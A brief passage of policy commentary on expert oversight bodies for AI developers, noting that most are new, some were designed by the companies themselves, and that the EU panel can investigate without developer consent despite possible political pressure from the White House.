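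These cases also don't show that an expert body must give up power to be independent. Most of the bodies are less than three years old, and the companies designed several of them for themselves. The EU's arrangement is the most worth watching because its experts can start an investigation without the developer's consent. If the panel sends an alert about a popular American model, the commissioners will have to decide whether to act on it while the White House is threatening them with serious consequences.
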